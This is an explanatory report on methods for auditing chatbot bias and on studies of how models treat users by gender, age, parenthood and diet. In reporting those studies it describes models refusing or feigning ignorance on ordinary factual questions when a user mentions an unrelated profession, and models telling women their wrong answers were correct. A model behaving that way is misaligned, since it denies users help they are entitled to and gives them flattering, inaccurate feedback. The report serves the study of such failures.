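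The benefit depends on the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human labels. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4, where human labels are equivalent to roughly one and a half times as many without the classifier, and advises against using a classifier with a value below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.67 for group A and 0.35 for group B, so 200 human labels are equivalent to about 456 for A and 282 for B.

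The correction is still needed when the classifier agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which researchers often call almost perfect, but about 37% of tests still showed a difference that didn't exist, compared with the usual target of 5%. A classifier that makes few random errors but consistently favours one group can produce a very convincing false gap.

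Arawjo also constructed an example in which a judge scored longer text higher. A new setting made a chatbot's feedback shorter and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores showed no difference. After correction with just 15 human labels per version, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The same bias could distort an audit if answers to 68-year-olds are shorter than answers to 28-year-olds. The auditor could correct for it without suspecting it.

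*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects individual sentences instead of the group's total. In a simple version, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Give every sentence a known chance of being checked, such as one in five.
2. Have people label the sentences that come up.
3. Give each unchecked sentence the classifier's label, 1 or 0. Give each checked sentence the classifier's label plus (person's label − classifier's label) / chance of being checked.
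4. Average these values for each group, or use them in a regression that also includes the request and the wording of the cue.

If the classifier wrongly flagged a checked sentence, that sentence's value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4. For each such sentence, on average four other wrongly flagged sentences went unchecked and have a value of 1 each, so the five add up to zero, the correct total.

When every sentence has the same chance of being checked, the average is about the same as with basic prediction-powered inference. An auditor can also check suspicious sentences more often without biasing the result, as long as every sentence's chance of being checked is known and above zero. The full method also trains a model to predict the people's labels from the classifier's labels and other information. Arawjo prefers prediction-powered inference, partly because earlier work found that design-based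 supervised learning performed inconsistently, for reasons nobody has explained.

### When the raters' own group matters

These methods assume that each sentence has one correct label, but a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old may honestly disagree about whether "Take it slowly at first" is patronising. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (March 2026) therefore estimates a separate average for each group of raters. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were, then compared its average ratings with those from people in three age groups.

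GPT-5.2's error was largest for raters aged 50 and over on both tasks. For offensiveness, its average was off by 25 to 28 percentage points for this group, depending on the prompt, compared with 8 to 14 points for raters aged 18 to 34. Telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a person of the rater's age, gender and education didn't reduce the error for the oldest group, which was 28 points with that prompt. An auditor who wants to know what older users find patronising should therefore ask older people instead of telling a model to answer as one.

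With 200 human ratings in total, prediction-powered inference reduced the error for the oldest group to 5.6 points. The researchers also tried using the first ratings to predict where GPT-5.2 was least accurate, then collecting more ratings there. This lowered the oldest group's error to 5.2 points but raised the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points. For politeness, the same approach lowered the oldest group's error from 13.6 to 11.2 points but raised the average error from 6.4 to 7.1 points.

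However, another model's error rates for irony, sarcasm and hate speech did not differ significantly between rater groups. The researchers recommend using the first ratings to check whether error varies by group, and sampling evenly if it doesn't.

### Correcting the gap or labelling the pairs

Crayton's study shows that a correction can be uninformative when few labels are available. The study measured an 11.3-point gap between insisting that an invented thing existed and asking the model to reconsider. To correct this gap, Crayton used 48 checked answers per prompt to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt.

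| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scorer, corrected | 3.2 points | −14.6 to +19.7 |
| Reference labels on the matched cases | 7.0 points | +2.1 to +11.8 |

The corrected interval ranges from a large decrease to a large increase. The reference labels show an increase. Because the cases are matched, differences between questions largely cancel out.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second row uses 600 reference labels and the first only 96. Even with 300 checked answers per prompt, Lee and colleagues' formula suggests that the corrected interval would extend about ten points either way, twice as far as with direct labelling. The matched labels are also uncertain, since the two language models that supplied them disagreed on almost 5% of answers across the whole matched set. Changing 21 of the 600 labels could eliminate the gap, depending on which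 ones changed.

Even finding out whether a classifier's errors differ between groups takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires about 292 truly negative answers per condition. If 20% of a group's sentences reflect the persona, people would need to label about 365 random sentences to find 292 negative ones. The estimate treats answers as independent, so an auditor who takes several sentences from each answer would probably need more.

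If the auditor cares about one gap and can get several hundred human labels, it is usually best to label matched answers directly. In the small design, the auditor would pick requests and wordings at random and have people label the answers to both the "68" and the "28" version of each. The classifier is worth using when there are far more sentences than people can label and its labels agree well enough with theirs. PPI++ can then use the same matched labels to correct the classifier's count.

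### What no correction can repair

All these methods adjust the classifier's count towards what people would have counted under the same rule, so they don't help if the rule is wrong. Suppose the rule counts every sentence that "suits a busy parent", and both the classifier and the raters flag every 20-minute recipe. Sensitivity and specificity will be close to 1, so the correction will barely change the result. The auditor wanted to count sentences that the model wrote because the user has children, but will have an accurate count of quick recipes instead.

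Better labels also can't fix a comparison between the wrong prompts. In another of Crayton's comparisons, the reference labels showed a 15-point gap across 100 matched pairs, with an interval well above zero. Crayton set the result aside because one of the prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so the gap didn't measure the effect of pressure alone. Similarly, with a cue such as "mum of three", even perfect labels couldn't separate the effect of gender from that of parental status.

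## What audits have found for gender, age, parental status and diet

There appears to be no direct audit of how chatbots treat parents or vegans, so the evidence for those users comes from tests of other personal details. Audits of gender and age exist, but newer models have replaced most of the models those audits tested.

### Gender in ordinary chats

The audit closest to everyday use dates from 2024. Eloundou and colleagues took about 1.1 million real ChatGPT prompts and generated new responses as if the user had a typically male or typically female first name, which they gave the model through saved memory or custom instructions. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all since superseded.

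In one request for 5 projects for "ECE", ChatGPT interpreted the abbreviation as either early childhood education or engineering, and the user's name affected how often it chose each. The difference between names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

GPT-4o judged the responses in pairs. At first the researchers told it which response had gone to the woman, and it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels. They then hid the labels and asked GPT-4o whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which response would be the woman's. The score is the share of all pairs where its guess matched the real names minus the share where its guess was reversed. For example, if it sees a stereotype in 10 of 1,000 pairs and guesses nine of them correctly, the score is (9 −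 1) / 1,000, or 0.8%. Random differences between responses should match a stereotype about as often as they reverse it, so the subtraction should roughly cancel them out.

The score was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of English chats, but higher for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models averaged below 1% on all 66 tasks. GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's responses, including their accuracy and clarity, and the ratings did not differ significantly between men and women.

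Scores also depended on how the model received the name. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from saved memory as when it came from custom instructions. This may be because OpenAI presented custom instructions to the model with a note that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers asked people to rate 50 pairs of responses. The correlation between the people's average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86, and it was similarly strong for male and female raters. This is good agreement, but the researchers had chosen pairs from across the whole range of scores. Most ordinary pairs score close to zero, so a sample of those would tend to produce a lower correlation. Fifty pairs are also too few to show whether GPT-4o judged stories as accurately as legal documents, so the differences between tasks could partly come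 from differences in its accuracy.

GPT-4o was less reliable at judging subtler differences. It judged the response to the female name to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But its judgments on this question had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's, and in one example it was completely certain that one response was simpler while people leaned slightly towards the other. Eloundou and colleagues treat these results as a proof of concept.

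The low scores also measure only the effect of a first name. Models often don't pick up what a name implies, as Tonneau and colleagues found for race, so a user who writes "I'm a woman" could get a different result.

### Test questions, grading and salaries

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer models have replaced. The differences ranged from almost none to marked, depending on the task.

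The models first answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons by sex, ethnicity or migrant status, five showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the prompt assigned the identity to the model ("You are a female"), so this result is about role-play rather than how accurately the models answer women.

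In the other two experiments, the user began with "I am a female" or "I am a male", answered one of the same questions and asked whether the answer was correct. Some models accepted women's answers significantly more often than men's, and none accepted men's significantly more often. The models were more lenient towards women even when the answer was wrong. A woman who is told that her wrong answer is right receives worse help, even though the leniency may look like a bias in women's favour.

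In the third experiment, the researchers asked models what salary to request for a junior or senior "Specialist" job in Denver, in one of five fields. They collected 30 responses for each combination and report that several models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men. Across all user descriptions, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

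Only 40 of those 400 comparisons are between men and women, though, and the total doesn't show how many of the 40 were significant. For each job, each model had one comparison between men and women, six between ethnic groups and three between kinds of migrant. The 30 responses also all came from the same wording, so they don't show whether a differently phrased question would produce the same gap.

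Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found a salary gap in the opposite direction, with Llama 3 recommending higher starting salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference for any gender or ethnic group was just over $400, or 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, both now superseded. Each question followed a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot and did not state the user's gender. The 8,011 conversations came from 1,396 people who had given their gender, age and other details.

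Different cues may explain the disagreement, since Weeber and colleagues also found that gaps can change or reverse when the same attribute is conveyed in another way. The questions also differed in detail. "Senior Specialist in Medicine" could mean many different jobs, so the model has to fill in the details and may use the user's sex to do so. Kearney and colleagues gave the job title, type of company, city, qualifications, experience and duties, which leaves less to fill in. The two studies also used different models, so their results can't show which of these differences mattered most.

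Kearney and colleagues found other gender differences, which don't consistently favour one group. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although none of the eligibility rules depended on gender. Llama 3 was more likely to give women legal answers that favoured them. In some subject areas, the models' answers to women and men differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

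That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because with about 8,000 conversations before each question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The researchers report differences on yes-or-no questions in log-odds, and the scales on their charts for gender and ethnicity reach only about 0.1. A difference of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. They also chose medical and legal questions that each model was especially unsure about, where a small influence changes the answer most. The differences would probably be smaller on questions with an obvious answer.

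### Wording associated with women

A person's writing style can also hint at their gender, though not reliably. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested features that earlier research found more common in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write one version of each with these features and one without. GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all since replaced by newer models, then responded to both versions.

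The researchers used standard formulas to score the responses on measures such as word length, reading level and formality. The wording associated with women generally led to shorter words and easier text, most clearly in emails and job applications. It also led to less formal text in all three types of document. The researchers also say in the paper's summary that the responses were shorter, but the word count fell significantly only in GPT-4's emails.

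Adding "Sign off as" and a male or female name to the request made no difference to GPT-4's responses. The researchers could use the Llama model's internal activity to identify which of the two wordings was used with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. This suggests that the name was a much weaker signal, at least in that model.

The researchers argue that the models weren't just copying the style of the request, because measures of the request explained at most about a third of the variation in the same measures of the response. In their example, however, a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" got a reply that opened with "I'd be happy to help" and some chat about structure before the draft, while the direct request got only the email. If the formulas covered the whole reply, some of the difference comes from the chat around the email, which the user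 would delete.

The plainer emails also weren't clearly worse. A hiring manager might think less of an informal job application, but many people would want an email to their team to be easier to read. Men who write with these features would get the same responses, and few real prompts contain them. Van Koevering and Field found hedges in 5.1% of the full-sentence prompts from one large collection and tag questions in 0.66%, so a request full of them exaggerates how most women write.

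| Study and task | How the model learned the gender | How the researchers scored the answers | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues: everyday chats | Stored first name | GPT-4o as judge | Harmful stereotypes below 0.1%; no difference in quality |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues: checking an answer | Statement | "Yes" or "No" | Answers accepted more often by some models |
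| Sorokovikova and colleagues: salary | Statement | Dollar figure | Lower figures from several models |
| Kearney and colleagues: salary | Earlier conversation | Dollar figure | Higher figures from Llama 3 |
| Van Koevering and Field: work documents | Wording | Text formulas | Plainer and less formal |
| Van Koevering and Field: work documents | Sign-off name | Text formulas | No difference |

Only the result in the first row depends on a judge that could misread the answers, so labelling errors can't explain why the two salary studies disagree or why wording mattered when names didn't.

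### Accuracy and refusals

Vijjini and colleagues tested whether stating the user's identity in the system message, such as "a woman" or "a senior citizen", changes a model's accuracy and safety. Their models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, which have all been superseded. They measured accuracy on general-knowledge, maths and programming questions. To measure safety, they sent the models requests they shouldn't fulfil, such as one for a dirty joke, and used an automatic classifier to decide whether each response was harmful.

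To summarise the differences, they calculated how far the identities' scores typically were from the average for all identities. If half the identities were two points above average on accuracy, half were two points below, and all had the same safety score, the result would be 2. For three large open models, the combined result for accuracy and safety ranged from 1.63 to 4.76.

This measure can't be negative, so random variation alone would make it greater than zero. The researchers measured the variation for GPT-3.5 by running the general-knowledge questions three times with no identity, which gave an accuracy of 69.6%, plus or minus 2.4 points. The scores for 12 of the 31 identities fell outside that range. This is reasonable evidence that stating an identity can affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that the identities differ from each other. Adding any identity lowered accuracy in GPT-3.5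 but raised it in GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5's answers to users described as a "man" were among its least accurate for any gender identity. Several models gave more harmful responses when the user stated a gender, and "non-binary person" tended to make responses less safe across models. Saying that the user was a minor usually made responses safer. Most people would probably want this, since a joke that is fine for an adult may not be fine for a 12-year-old, but the same difference between a man and a woman would be hard to justify.

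The classifier had agreed well with people in earlier research, but overall agreement wouldn't show whether it made more errors on answers to some groups of users than to others. If a model writes to minors in a gentler tone, for example, the classifier might mistake gentle wording for a safe answer.

### Age in real conversations

Kearney and colleagues call their results for age among the most concerning in their study. The models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor than users aged 18 to 24 with the same symptoms. They also recommended lower salaries to older users for the same job and qualifications, and gave them more politically conservative answers to factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. A doctor had checked that the medical advice shouldn't depend on who was asking. The answers were all "Yes", "No" or a dollar figure,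 so scoring them didn't require a judge. The paper gives the sizes of the age differences only in charts.

The political result may reflect the opinions people had already expressed rather than their age. Participants could choose any topic in some of the original conversations, but in others they had to discuss their values or something controversial. A 70-year-old might have spent several messages defending a conservative position just before the question about climate change, and the model might then have agreed with that position. The researchers controlled for the type of conversation, but not for the views people expressed in it.

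This explanation works less well for the medical and salary questions, where political opinions should hardly matter. But the conversations could have contained other clues. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have stated their age or other facts about themselves. Someone who had mentioned being retired might get an odd answer about a starting salary, and it would be hard to tell whether their age or their retirement caused it.

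The study is therefore good evidence that older people's conversations led these two models to different answers. Finding out why would take counterfactual pairs.

### Age and gender in speech

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* comes closer to isolating age. It tested eight recent models that take speech as input, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. Each model was given the beginning of a short text, spoken by a synthetic voice, and chose between two continuations, one that matched a stereotype about the speaker's age or gender and one that went against it. Stereotypes about older people included being forgetful, resistant to change or bad with technology.

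The researchers gave each model either the speaker's voice or only a transcript, and in half of the conditions they added a written line stating the speaker's age or gender. The table shows how often, on average, the eight models chose the stereotypical continuation. A balanced model would choose it half the time.

| Speaker | Transcript only | Voice only | Voice and statement | Transcript and statement |
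|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 46% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Young | 50% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| Woman | 55% | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Man | 43% | 42% | 45% | 49% |

Stating that the speaker was elderly raised the share by 20 points compared with the voice alone. The increase for women was about five points. For older speakers, the statement had the same effect with a transcript as with a voice, so most of the stereotyping seems to come from the underlying language model and not from how it processes speech.

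The models chose these continuations 57% of the time for female voices and 55% of the time with the transcript alone, which gave no information about the speaker's gender. The female voice added only two percentage points, so the 57% figure on its own would overstate any bias.

The near-perfect balance for elderly voices is also weak evidence that the models don't stereotype by age. Audio Flamingo 3 identified none of the elderly speakers by voice, so it couldn't have stereotyped them on that basis. Qwen3-Omni identified 88.1% of them but chose the stereotypical continuation only 53.1% of the time, which rose to 85.3% when the prompt stated the speaker's age. At least one model could therefore detect that a speaker was elderly, but relied heavily on that fact only when it was given in writing.

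The 20-point increase probably overstates what would happen in a normal chat. The models were continuing the speaker's own words, not answering a question. They had to pick one of two sentences, and a model given "The speaker of the audio is elderly" had few other clues, so it could reasonably have used the statement as a hint. The age test also used only 67 texts and only male voices. The researchers chose the texts by hand, discarding ones where the continuation depended on something other than age, and two of them discussed every disagreement.

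They also tested whether the models could use gender when it was relevant. The models chose answers to health questions such as whether to take an iron supplement, where the advice may differ because iron deficiency is more common in women who menstruate. When the models could judge gender only from the speaker's voice, they chose the matching answer 82.6% of the time for women and 31.9% for men. But they mostly chose the women's answer whoever was speaking, and they chose it 77.9% of the time when there was no voice at all. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, they chose the matching answer about 99% of the time for women and 92% for men.

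The same statement therefore both increased stereotyping and made useful tailoring possible. The researchers didn't run a similar test of tailoring for older people because they couldn't define what an elderly speaker needs without assumptions that might themselves be stereotypes.

### Parental status

No published audit appears to compare a chatbot's answers to mothers, fathers and people without children. The 23 identities that Vijjini and colleagues added to their original 31 include janitors, lawyers and people from Iceland, but no parents. Kearney and colleagues compared users by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and region, and Sorokovikova and colleagues compared them by sex, ethnicity and migrant status.

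The gap matters most for salary advice. If a model suggests a lower figure to a woman, that might reflect an assumption that she has children or will have them soon. Researchers can't test this with "I am a female" alone, but they could by varying gender and parental status together.

There are hints that models associate women with children. Eloundou and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-4o mini that had not yet gone through the final stage of training. Asked "What is 44:4", it described a ratio of adults to infants to a user named Melissa, and chromosomes and genetic algorithms to a user named Anthony. The finished version answered 11 for both. They warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses. Across four models, however, the final stage of training made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common on the tasks they checked.

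A badly designed test could also make models look biased against mothers when they aren't. In one item from the original version of the speech test, a woman says that she is a parent of three sons and has gone to the grocery store. The test counted it as stereotypical if the text continued with her kissing and hugging them. In the alternative, she stole food and threatened to kill anyone who came after her. Nearly any model would choose the first continuation, whether or not it stereotypes mothers. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* removed the item for this reason.

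Third-person tests, such as those of how models judge mothers who apply for jobs or seek custody of their children, don't show whether models answer parents differently. The results for age suggest that this is worth testing directly. The large effect came from stating age outright rather than from the voice, and parents usually tell a chatbot outright that they have children.

### Diet

There also appears to be no audit comparing the quality of a chatbot's answers to the same requests from vegans and meat eaters. The available evidence is narrower, covering whether an irrelevant fact about the user makes answers less accurate and whether models remember a relevant one.

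The closest study on accuracy is *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which put a short description of the user before factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee researcher asking about the history of their own field. Others were chosen at random, so an orthodontist might ask about a river. Every prompt also told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models, which have all been superseded.

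| Model and questions | No description | Fitting description | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, biomedical | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biomedical | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, biomedical | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, biomedical | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, trivia | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trivia | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
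| Llama 4 Maverick, trivia | 89.1 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, trivia | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

Random descriptions more than halved Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on biomedical questions. Its accuracy rose with fitting descriptions, so the extra text alone can't be the cause of the drop. The more capable models lost 3 to 9 points on the biomedical questions and less than one point on trivia.

Much of the loss came from models declining to answer rather than giving wrong facts. The researchers examined 2,000 cases where a random description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model claimed not to know, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. For instance, when a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, one model replied that this had nothing to do with swimming and that it had no relevant knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of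 the sorting with one researcher's guidance, so these counts are approximate.

A vegan who asks about compound interest could in principle run into the same problem, though the study doesn't report results for diet. The effect might well be smaller, since "I'm vegan" gives less information about a person than a description of their career does. A chatbot could disadvantage vegans in this way without any stereotype about them, by treating whatever they mention about themselves as the topic of the conversation.

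A 2025 benchmark called PrefEval tests a separate skill, which is remembering and following preferences that users mentioned earlier. Food is one of its 20 topics. Without a reminder, most of the ten models it tested, which are no longer current, followed the preference less than 10% of the time after about ten exchanges on other subjects. That figure covers all the topics, so it may be higher or lower for diet. It also doesn't compare groups of users, although forgetting a diet is clearly worse for a vegan than for someone who eats everything.

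Instructions that reduce bias can also make a model worse at identifying the user. Vijjini and colleagues tested several instructions meant to reduce the differences between identities. One of them, "Do not refuse to answer solely based on the user's identity", lowered their bias score for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.53 to 2.09. But in a separate check of how often a model could correctly identify the user, the same instruction cut the rate from 92.3% to 41.7%. That loss wouldn't matter for an explanation of compound interest, but a vegan asking for dinner ideas might get a recipe with beef.
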